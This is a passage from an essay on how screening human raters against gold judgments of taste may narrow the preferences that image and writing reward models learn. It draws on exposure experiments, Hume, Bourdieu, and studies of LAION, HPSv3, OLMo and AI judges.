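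About eight seconds of viewing was apparently enough to shift preferences by nine points, but that doesn't show that exposure produced the original 57%. Authors may have reproduced some pictures more often because they were better, and viewers may have responded to both quality and familiarity. Cutting acknowledges this possibility but prefers the explanation that needs only one process. His pictures also all came from accomplished painters, so he couldn't tell whether exposure would have the same effect on preferences for poor work.

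*How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that addressed this question by comparing landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, with pictures by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* names Kinkade's *A Peaceful Retreat* as one of the pictures. More than 100 students took part, according to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*. One group saw some pictures once and others four or five times during classes, while a control group saw none. Both groups then rated all the pictures.

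The students liked Kinkade's pictures less after seeing them repeatedly. In their summary, the researchers say only that this didn't happen with Millais, whereas the University of Leeds quotes one of them as saying that students liked the Millais pictures more. Either way, the drop for Kinkade is the important result, because an effect that always increased liking could not have produced it.

Meskin and colleagues conclude that people respond to quality as well as familiarity. But they compared only Kinkade and Millais, who differ in many ways besides merit. Repetition may also strengthen whatever viewers felt at first. Cutting cites an earlier study of abstract paintings in which repeated viewing raised or lowered viewers' liking depending on their first response. If the Leeds students disliked Kinkade's paintings from the start, seeing them repeatedly may just have strengthened that dislike,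 and a group that had grown up with his pictures might have reacted the other way.

Meskin and colleagues suggest repeated viewing as a rough test of whether a work is bad. While planning further experiments, they considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan as examples of bad art, but dropped them after coming to like them. That is reasonable if repeated viewing reveals quality. But researchers who remove every "bad" painting that improves with familiarity can't then use the remaining ones to show that bad paintings don't improve. They would need to choose the bad paintings beforehand, on other grounds.

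The two studies suggest that exposure can keep one good painting more popular than an equally good one, but may not keep a poor one popular. If so, a work's survival is some evidence that it is good, but weak evidence that it is better than a competent work from the same period. A developer could use lasting works to derive rules and show candidates clear examples of them, but shouldn't mark a candidate wrong for preferring a forgotten poem to a lasting one of similar quality.

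### Poems without names

I. A. Richards, a literary critic at Cambridge, removed reputation from the test by withholding the poets' names. In the experiments behind *Practical Criticism* (1929), he asked readers, mostly students of English, for written comments on unsigned poems. Their verdicts often conflicted with the poets' standing. Poems by John Donne and Gerard Manley Hopkins did poorly, while readers liked some verse by writers few people now remember.

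Richards blamed the students' reading, though one could also conclude that reputation is a bad guide. He found that many of his students had failed to understand what a poem was saying, and that others had reacted to its subject with a ready-made feeling. A developer can check for misreadings without ranking the poems. If a candidate dismisses a sonnet by Donne, the developer can ask her to paraphrase it. Her reason for disliking the sonnet is poor if she has misunderstood it, but she may have a considered objection if her paraphrase is accurate.

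Hopkins shows why the second possibility deserves attention. Most of his poems were first published in 1918, long after his death, and his fame was still growing when Richards published the book. The readers who disliked Hopkins therefore weren't contradicting a long-established judgment.

### Forecasting what another audience will choose

A developer can test candidates against a record of what a living audience chose, instead of waiting for centuries of readers. For example, it can show a candidate two stories that 500 library members have voted on and ask what percentage preferred the first. Because the vote records what those members preferred, the developer can mark the forecast without deciding which story is better. The table shows invented results for four pairs.

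| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library members who chose the first story | 80% | 35% | 60% | 45% | |
| Forecast by a candidate who knows the audience | 75% | 40% | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| Same forecast every time | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 15 points |
| Forecast by a candidate who assumes that others share her taste | 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 40 points |

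The third row is the baseline a rater has to beat, because anyone who knows the audience's average can repeat it for every pair and do far better than a person who assumes the audience shares her preferences.

Forecasting measures whether a candidate knows a taste, which is different from having it. An editor may predict exactly which romances will sell without enjoying any of them. The difference also affects ordinary gold tests. In the two-school model, a careful rater from school B who gives her own opinions averages 0.66 on school A's test and passes 28% of the time. If she can predict school A's answer on 85% of the disputed pairs and gives her predictions instead, her average score rises to about 0.89 and her chance of passing to 98%, although her taste hasn't changed.

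A candidate who passed by predicting what school A wants may go back to her own preferences once hired, and the developer will then have admitted someone the test was supposed to exclude. If she keeps predicting, her ratings will reflect the developer's preferences rather than her own. The developer should therefore tell candidates which question to answer, and could ask both "Which do you prefer?" and "Which will most of these readers prefer?"

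A candidate may disagree with other readers but forecast their judgments well. She evidently knows what they like, so ignorance of their taste doesn't explain her disagreement. She also shows part of what Hume meant by freedom from prejudice, since she can take up another audience's point of view. But good forecasts don't prove that she sees what those readers see in a story. She may have learned only that they favor long stories with happy endings. A reward model makes the same kind of forecast and may rely on equally crude cues.

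Accurate forecasts may be enough for a company that only wants to please a known audience, but they don't show what the candidate herself feels when she reads a story.

Asking candidates to forecast which stories people will still be reading in ten years would come closer to the test of time, but the project will probably be over before the results are known. Distinguishing a candidate who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing would also take about 100 forecasts, by the usual standard of two standard errors. Using older books would avoid the wait, but candidates might already know which ones lasted. And since promotion helps books survive, a candidate might forecast well by understanding publicity rather than by judging quality.

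### When an informed minority is right

Forecasts of other people's answers can also reveal that a majority is wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), by Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, introduced a method that asks people for their own answer and for a forecast of how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group had forecast.

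Suppose 100 people taste the wine from Hume's cask and say whether it contains iron. 30% of them will taste iron if it is there, and 5% will imagine that they taste it if it isn't. Everyone knows these rates and initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the wine contains iron.

A person who tastes iron thinks there is an 86% chance that it is there, so she answers yes and expects about 26% of the group to do the same. A person who tastes nothing still thinks there is a 42% chance. He answers no and expects about 16% to answer yes. If the cask really does contain iron, 30 people give the first forecast and 70 give the second, so the average forecast is

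0.3 × 26% + 0.7 × 16% ≈ 19%

| What is in the cask | Answered yes | Average forecast of yes | Majority answer | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 30% | 19% | No | Yes |
| No iron | 5% | 16% | No | No |

The method works here because nobody is certain whether there is iron. Each person's forecast of how many people will taste it lies between 5%, the rate if there is no iron, and 30%, the rate if there is. If there is iron, the actual 30% must exceed the average forecast, and if there isn't, the actual 5% must fall below it. The method therefore chooses the answer of the 30 people who taste iron over that of the other 70, and nobody has to decide beforehand who has the more delicate palate.

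In one of the 2017 paper's tasks, art professionals and students looked at reproductions of twentieth-century works, estimated their market prices and predicted other people's estimates. Across all the paper's tasks combined, which also included general knowledge and medical diagnosis, the method made fewer errors than a majority vote. But the researchers marked the art answers against each work's known price, so a person could do well by knowing the market, whatever she thought of the pictures.

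The proof assumes that the participants are all trying to discover the same fact, but a preference between two good poems may not involve a fact. Suppose 60 of 100 readers prefer the tidy goldfish poem and 40 prefer the one with the better idea. If the 60 expect 80% of readers to choose the tidy poem, and the 40 expect 70% to, the average forecast is 76%. The tidy poem's actual share is only 60%, so the other poem wins. If the two groups instead expect 55% and 50%, the average forecast is 53% and the tidy poem wins, even though no reader's preference has changed.

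The method is better suited to questions about what is in a work. If a few careful readers notice that a character mentions a letter before it arrives, and realize most people will miss this, their answer may well be surprisingly popular. A developer could use that answer as a gold judgment about the plot, then confirm it by checking the scene.

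## Whether screening entrenches one school of taste

People who notice what others miss can correct a majority only if they are still in the rater pool. Critics of screening worry that tests and filters remove such people, and that the loss grows with each round of training. Their argument is a chain of five claims:

1. The gold judgments reflect one school of taste.
2. Screening narrows the rater pool to that school.
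3. The reward model learns the school's preferences.
4. The model trained on those scores writes or draws in the school's style.
5. That model's outputs and the surviving raters supply the next gold judgments.

The best evidence comes from image models, whose makers have published more about their raters than the makers of writing models have. No published study appears to have followed one project through all five steps.

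### Narrow taste without a screen

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor predicts how much people would like an image, on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, used it to select pictures from the web. Stability AI then trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on those pictures.

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the ratings behind the predictor. About 60% of the rated images came from an English-language photography contest site whose members voted on entries. Another 34% were rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87.4% of that group's ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest. LAION's founder then weighted the three sets according to his own "subjective taste".

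Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common cutoff for high quality, and 132 of those were oil paintings or Japanese woodblock prints. Many of the museum's images are photographs of armor, pottery and other objects, which makes the low scores partly hard to interpret. A second test, on paintings, is easier to interpret. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, but to only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 4,968 abstract paintings.

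This is good evidence that a scoring model can favor one school, but screening didn't cause it, because nobody tested the contest voters or the volunteers against gold judgments. The developer's choice of where to find ratings mattered more, and averaging probably contributed. The contest pictures had about 210 votes each, and the original study of them found that voters disagreed most about unconventional pictures. LAION's founder trained the predictor on average scores, which hide that disagreement.

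### A gold test that feeds a reward model

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes an image reward model whose raters first had to pass a gold test. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of images, and candidates had to match the artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each new pair, and the team trained the model only on pairs with a confidence above 95%. The paper doesn't define confidence, but it can't be the share of raters who agreed, because a pair on which eight of nine raters (89%) agreed has a confidence of 98%.

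The artists reached 80% "convergence" with one another. If that means a typical artist agreed with the group's verdict on 80% of pairs, she would pass the test only about 63% of the time. In the two-school model, the same pass mark would admit 96% of careful raters from the school that wrote the gold judgments and 14% from the other. But Ma and colleagues don't report how many candidates failed or what those candidates preferred, so outsiders can't tell whether the test narrowed the real pool. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, complain that 88.95% of the raters were between 18 and 40, but recruitment alone could have caused that.

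The confidence filter instead drops most disputed pairs, as the unanimity rule did in the earlier 60/40 pool. Keeping only pairs on which at least eight of nine raters agree would cut disputed pairs from 30% of that pool's data to about 3%. The reward model must then generalize from undisputed pairs to disputed ones. If every rater prefers a sharp photograph to one blurred by accident, the model may learn to give deliberate blur a lower score as well.

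Guo and colleagues found this sort of behavior in a test that used 300 image captions, which they rewrote to request qualities that raters usually dislike, such as harsh lighting or a gloomy mood. An image generator drew one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten caption, and a reward model chose which of the two better fitted the rewritten caption. They checked its choices against those of a large vision-language model, whose judgments agreed closely with human ones (a kappa of 0.80).

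HPSv3 was right 38.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. BLIP, an older program that matches pictures to text and wasn't trained on preferences, was right 96.5% of the time, so the requests weren't too hard to understand. When the caption described an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher than a happy one in only 19% of cases. It also gave about 10,000 real paintings a lower average score than it gave images from most current generators.

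There is therefore good support for the third link, that a reward model can learn a preference strong enough to override a user's request. It is much less clear how much of that preference comes from the gold test. Ma and colleagues told their raters to weigh artistry and fineness of detail as well as the match with the text, so HPSv3 partly did what its makers intended. Only about 43% of its 1.52 million training pairs came directly from the screened raters.

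Comparing the reward models in Guo and colleagues' test gives another clue. The middle column follows Ma and colleagues' description of each model's data.

| Reward model | Whose choices it learned from | Picked the picture that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Users of image generators | 85.1% |
| HPS | Users of image generators | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Annotators | 76.2% |
| MPS | Annotators | 70.6% |
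| HPSv2.1 | Annotators | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Annotators screened against artists, plus other sets | 38.1% |

The two models trained on users' choices did best. A person who has asked for a gloomy picture presumably wants one, whereas an annotator judging a stranger's request may just pick the picture that looks nicer. That would explain the ranking even if screening had no effect, and a comparison of six models of different ages and designs can't show whether it had one.

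### Screening, averaging and optimization

If a trained model ends up with one school's style, the developer could have caused it by choosing raters from that school, by combining everyone's preferences into one score, or by training the model hard to raise that score.

Suppose an untrained model is equally likely to answer a request with a tidy poem, which school A prefers, or a rough poem with a better idea, which school B prefers. The reward model scores the tidy poem higher by g. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes departures from the original model, with strength β. Optimal training under this penalty multiplies the odds of writing the tidy poem by exp(g/β). The table assumes that raters follow their own school 90% of the time.

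| Raters | Votes for the tidy poem | Tidy poems after training, β = 1 | Tidy poems after training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal schools, no screen | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal schools, after one gold test written by A | 72% | 72% | 98% |
| 60% A and 40% B, no screen | 58% | 58% | 78% |
| A only | 90% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

When the penalty β is 1, the model writes tidy poems as often as raters vote for them. A weaker penalty turns a modest majority among raters into a large majority in the model's output, even without screening, so a developer who dropped gold tests could still end up with a model that writes in one school's style. Screening matters most in the evenly divided pool, where one test shifts the model's output from an even mixture to almost all tidy poems.

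Real models do narrow during training, but only part of the narrowing happens at the stage that uses preferences. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave the openings of 3,353 human stories to four successive versions of OLMo, an open language model. The base model was trained only to predict text, and the second version was also trained to imitate example answers. The third added training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers through direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model, and the fourth added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

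Li and colleagues measured how much style varied across continuations of stories from *The New Yorker*, with human writing set at 1. The base model scored 6.03, which reflects erratic writing as well as variety. The score was 0.84 after imitation training, 0.49 after preference training, and 0.52 after the last stage. Most of the drop therefore came before preference training, though part of it may be due to the base model receiving its openings in a different format.

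By contrast, variation among five continuations of the same opening fell only to 83% of the base model's level after imitation, then to about 40% after preference training. So preference training reduced variety mainly by making the model's attempts at a given story more alike.

Other models lose variety at different stages of training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many plausible continuations a model still has as it writes a story. In a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, imitation cut this number by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In a 13-billion-parameter version, imitation cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that two OLMo lines with the same sequence of stages also lost variety at different points, and suggests that the breadth of the example answers caused the difference.

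The effect of reinforcement learning on variety seems to depend on what the training rewards. *Beyond Surface Alignment* compared DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on the same starting model and found that both narrowed its stories by almost the same amount. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a model trained only by reinforcement learning, with no reward for creative writing, kept nearly all of its variety.

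None of these studies tests human screening. The preference pairs behind OLMo 2, for example, came largely from AI judges. To isolate the effect of a gold test, researchers would need to train one model with the rejected candidates' choices and another without them, as proposed earlier, while keeping the imitation stage and the penalty the same.

Training does not necessarily impose an elite taste. Li and colleagues found that after training, OLMo's stories were closer in style to self-published and workshop fiction than to *The New Yorker*, whatever opening the model was given. The LAION predictor likewise scored Paris street scenes higher than Picasso.

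### Whether the loop closes

The fifth link has happened at least in part. Some of the pictures that trained the LAION predictor came from an early version of Stable Diffusion, and the predictor then chose training images for Stable Diffusion. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues similarly trained a filtering model on a hand-picked "golden" set, used it to select pairs from an older collection, and added 250,000 of those to the training data.

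These examples show that outputs and learned preferences return to the training data, but not that taste narrows each time. Ma and colleagues also interrupted one such loop. They noticed that the open-source aesthetic predictor was strongly biased toward oil paintings, so they trained a replacement on 20,000 newly annotated images before using it to choose photographs.

Developers increasingly let AI models judge other models' writing. If training that makes a model write predictably also makes it prefer predictable writing, AI judges could keep pushing models toward predictable writing without any human raters. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of small open models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. They measured how well a model from the other family could predict each story. After training, OLMo 2's stories were 7 to 9% less surprising per word fragment,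 and Zephyr's were 24 to 25% less surprising.

When the models were asked which of two stories was better, training did not increase any model's preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point in the central estimate. But the test used only ten story prompts, so the data can't rule out a shift of about five points on the most unequal pairs. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length and to which story came first. When asked which text was more creative, one trained judge preferred a story's words in scrambled order to the story itself 87% of the time. These models are small, and predictability isn't the same as a school of taste, but the result suggests that a model's taste doesn't have to follow its style.

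Another risk is that every company's AI judge has the same taste, so changing judges wouldn't bring in a new school. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, an October study of Korean pop music, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had 28 vision model configurations rank the silent music videos of 14 girl groups, and six audio model configurations rank the songs. Agreement within each group's catalog, measured by Kendall's W (1 means all the rankings are identical), ranged from 0.470 to 0.769 for videos and from 0.137 to 0.427 for songs.

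W depends on the number of judges, and six unrelated rankings would average about 0.17. Converting W to the average correlation between two configurations allows a fairer comparison. This correlation is 0.45 to 0.76 for videos, where the vision models clearly share preferences, and −0.04 to 0.31 for songs, where the audio models mostly don't. A configuration's ranking of videos also barely predicts how an audio model will rank the same songs, with an average correlation of 0.06.

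Shared training on human preferences is only one possible reason for the agreement about videos. The 28 configurations come from five model families, and many are the same model with reasoning mode on or off. All of them were prompted to consider choreography, camera work, styling and "production value", so their agreement may only reflect which videos cost more to make. Wang and colleagues had no human rankings for comparison.

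### Two good judges who differ

Hume would not have wanted a screen to produce agreement on everything. He thought that people choose a favorite author as they choose a friend, for a similar temperament. He wrote that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, so one reader can change favorites without ever having been wrong. He made a similar allowance for era and country. He wrote that French and English audiences did not enjoy a comedy by Terence in which the heroine never appears on stage, though the ancient Greeks and modern Italians, who were used to more reserved manners, had no trouble with it.

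Hume allowed a critic to prefer one kind of writing, but he thought it an error "to confine his approbation to one species or style" and condemn all the others. This limit is useful for screening. A person who likes satire best can still tell a good love poem from a bad one.

Suppose two candidates have both noticed planted changes, repeated their verdicts and given reasons that check out. One usually prefers tender stories and the other dry, political ones. A screen faithful to Hume would proceed like this:

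- Give each candidate an intact and a damaged story of the kind she likes less. If she can find the fault, her preference isn't due to inability to read that kind of story.
- When they disagree about a pair, ask each what is good in the story she rejected. If she misread the plot, let her correct her verdict. If she finds nothing good in any story of that kind, treat it as a sign of prejudice.
- If both still hold their views, admit both, record two verdicts, and don't use the pair as a gold judgment.

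This takes longer than counting matches, so a developer would probably reserve it for low-scoring candidates who agree with one another. The developer would also still have to decide which story the model should write.

Hume's tolerance did not extend to morals. He thought it was a real defect in a poem to describe vicious conduct without blaming it, and he was confident that he knew which conduct was vicious. A modern rater from another country might reasonably think that this confidence reflected one school of taste, that of eighteenth-century Edinburgh.

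### Taste as social position

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made a stronger objection in *Distinction* (1979), based on surveys of more than 1,200 people in 1960s France. He asked them which subjects would make a beautiful photograph. People with little schooling tended to choose a sunset or a first communion, while those with the most schooling were more likely to say that tree bark or cabbages could be beautiful. Bourdieu concluded that people learn to care about form over subject from their upbringing and education, and that this preference also marks their social rank.

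Barbara Herrnstein Smith, an American literary theorist, argues in *Contingencies of Value* (1988) that a work's value depends on the needs and circumstances of the people who use it. She objects that Hume's comparison of poor judges to a man with a fever lets one group treat its own circumstances as health and everyone else's as illness. A gold test does much the same when it records a rater's different preference as a mistake.

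If Bourdieu and Smith are right, admitting a second school doesn't solve the problem, because each school's standard would still express somebody's position. Their argument is strong against gold judgments between works of nearly equal quality. Ma and colleagues unintentionally give it some support by saying that their raters capture the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers", although their paper's title refers to human preference in general.

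Still, some differences between judges come from skill. If a reader doesn't notice that the maid mentions a will nobody has told her about, that reader has missed something in the story, whatever the reader's social class. She may have missed it because nobody taught her to read closely. That is a reason to distrust credentials and offer training, but her reading is still less accurate. Smith could reply that people still have to decide how much such accuracy matters to a story's value. That seems right, and the decision is roughly a choice between schools of taste, which a test of skill can't settle.

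A developer could find out how much of a dispute is due to skill by comparing raters from different backgrounds who are equally good at finding planted changes in the disputed kinds of work. If their verdicts still differ by background, a difference in that skill can't explain the disagreement.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
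| Separate pools | Each school has its own gold judgments, raters and reward model | A second set of tests and ratings | Who counts as a school, and which model a user gets |
| Fit to a named tradition | Raters judge how well a work suits a stated era or circle | Raters who know the tradition | Whether the tradition is any good, and whether it may change |
| Jury learning | A model predicts each rater's verdict, and the user chooses the mix of raters | Many verdicts from each identified rater | People the screen has already rejected |
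| Keeping contested items | Training uses the split in the votes instead of discarding the pair | Very little | Whether a split means a near tie or two schools |

Separate pools of raters give a clear signal for each school, because a reward model no longer averages opposite votes. But each pool's taste can still narrow, because its own majority sets its gold judgments. The method suits a few large, recognizable schools, such as formal and free verse. A poetry model built this way would not need a rule like xAI's against free-verse poets.

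Raters can judge fit instead of preference, for example by choosing which of two posters is the better example of design from around 2000. They can do this without sharing the taste, so one pool of raters can serve several schools. Wu and colleagues designed such questions for TasteBench, including some with a misleading era or circle to test whether a judge uses the label. They have written 20 of these items but have not collected expert verdicts on them or shown them to any model. Judging fit could reward pastiche, since a poster that changed a tradition might fit it badly.

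Gordon, Lam and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022 for detecting toxic comments. Their model learns from each comment, its ratings and who gave them, so it can estimate how a particular rater would judge a new comment. A user specifies a jury, for example six people from one group and six from another, and the system predicts the jurors' ratings and combines them. When content moderators chose their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed.

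For fiction, a magazine could ask for a jury of eight readers who love plain prose and four who love ornate prose. This makes the choice of school visible and easy to change, which no fixed rater pool allows. But the method needs each rater to judge enough stories to reveal her taste, and its predictions could reduce her to a crude type, such as a reader who likes short sentences. Somebody also has to choose the jury for users who don't pick one.

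The obvious first step is to keep contested items, because the developer has already paid for the votes. HPSv3 could have benefited from them. The model gives each image a range of likely scores as well as an average, so that it can express doubt where raters are inconsistent, but its developers had removed most of the pairs on which their raters disagreed. TasteBench is better designed in this respect, because it keeps for analysis any pairs that its agreement rule excludes from the main score. A developer who keeps such pairs can also check for more than one shared standard before deciding what a split means.

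### When one school is enough

A company that only wants a house style may not need any of these remedies. A children's publisher needs the same gentle tone on every page, and a user who likes a model's style wants it to stay the same. Raters from one school can easily provide that consistency, and if the company says which style it has chosen, people who dislike it can go elsewhere.

The makers of Flux Krea, an image generator, tuned it to their own team's taste, partly to avoid the glossy look of much AI art. They argued that averaging many people's preferences produces pictures that satisfy nobody. Guo and colleagues found that Flux Krea followed requests for unconventional images better than any other model in the Flux family. DanceFlux, which was tuned with a general reward model, did worst. In about 64% of cases, the image it made for an unconventional request fit that request no better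 than the image it made from the ordinary caption. Flux Krea started from a less processed version of the base model, so its makers' taste may explain little of its success, but the comparison is still evidence against the idea that tuning to one group's taste always makes a model narrower than tuning to averaged preferences would.

Guo and colleagues accept a model whose default pleases most people, as long as it produces something else when a user asks for it. A company with a declared style can meet the same condition. It can test this by prompting its model for the kind of picture or story its raters would have rejected.
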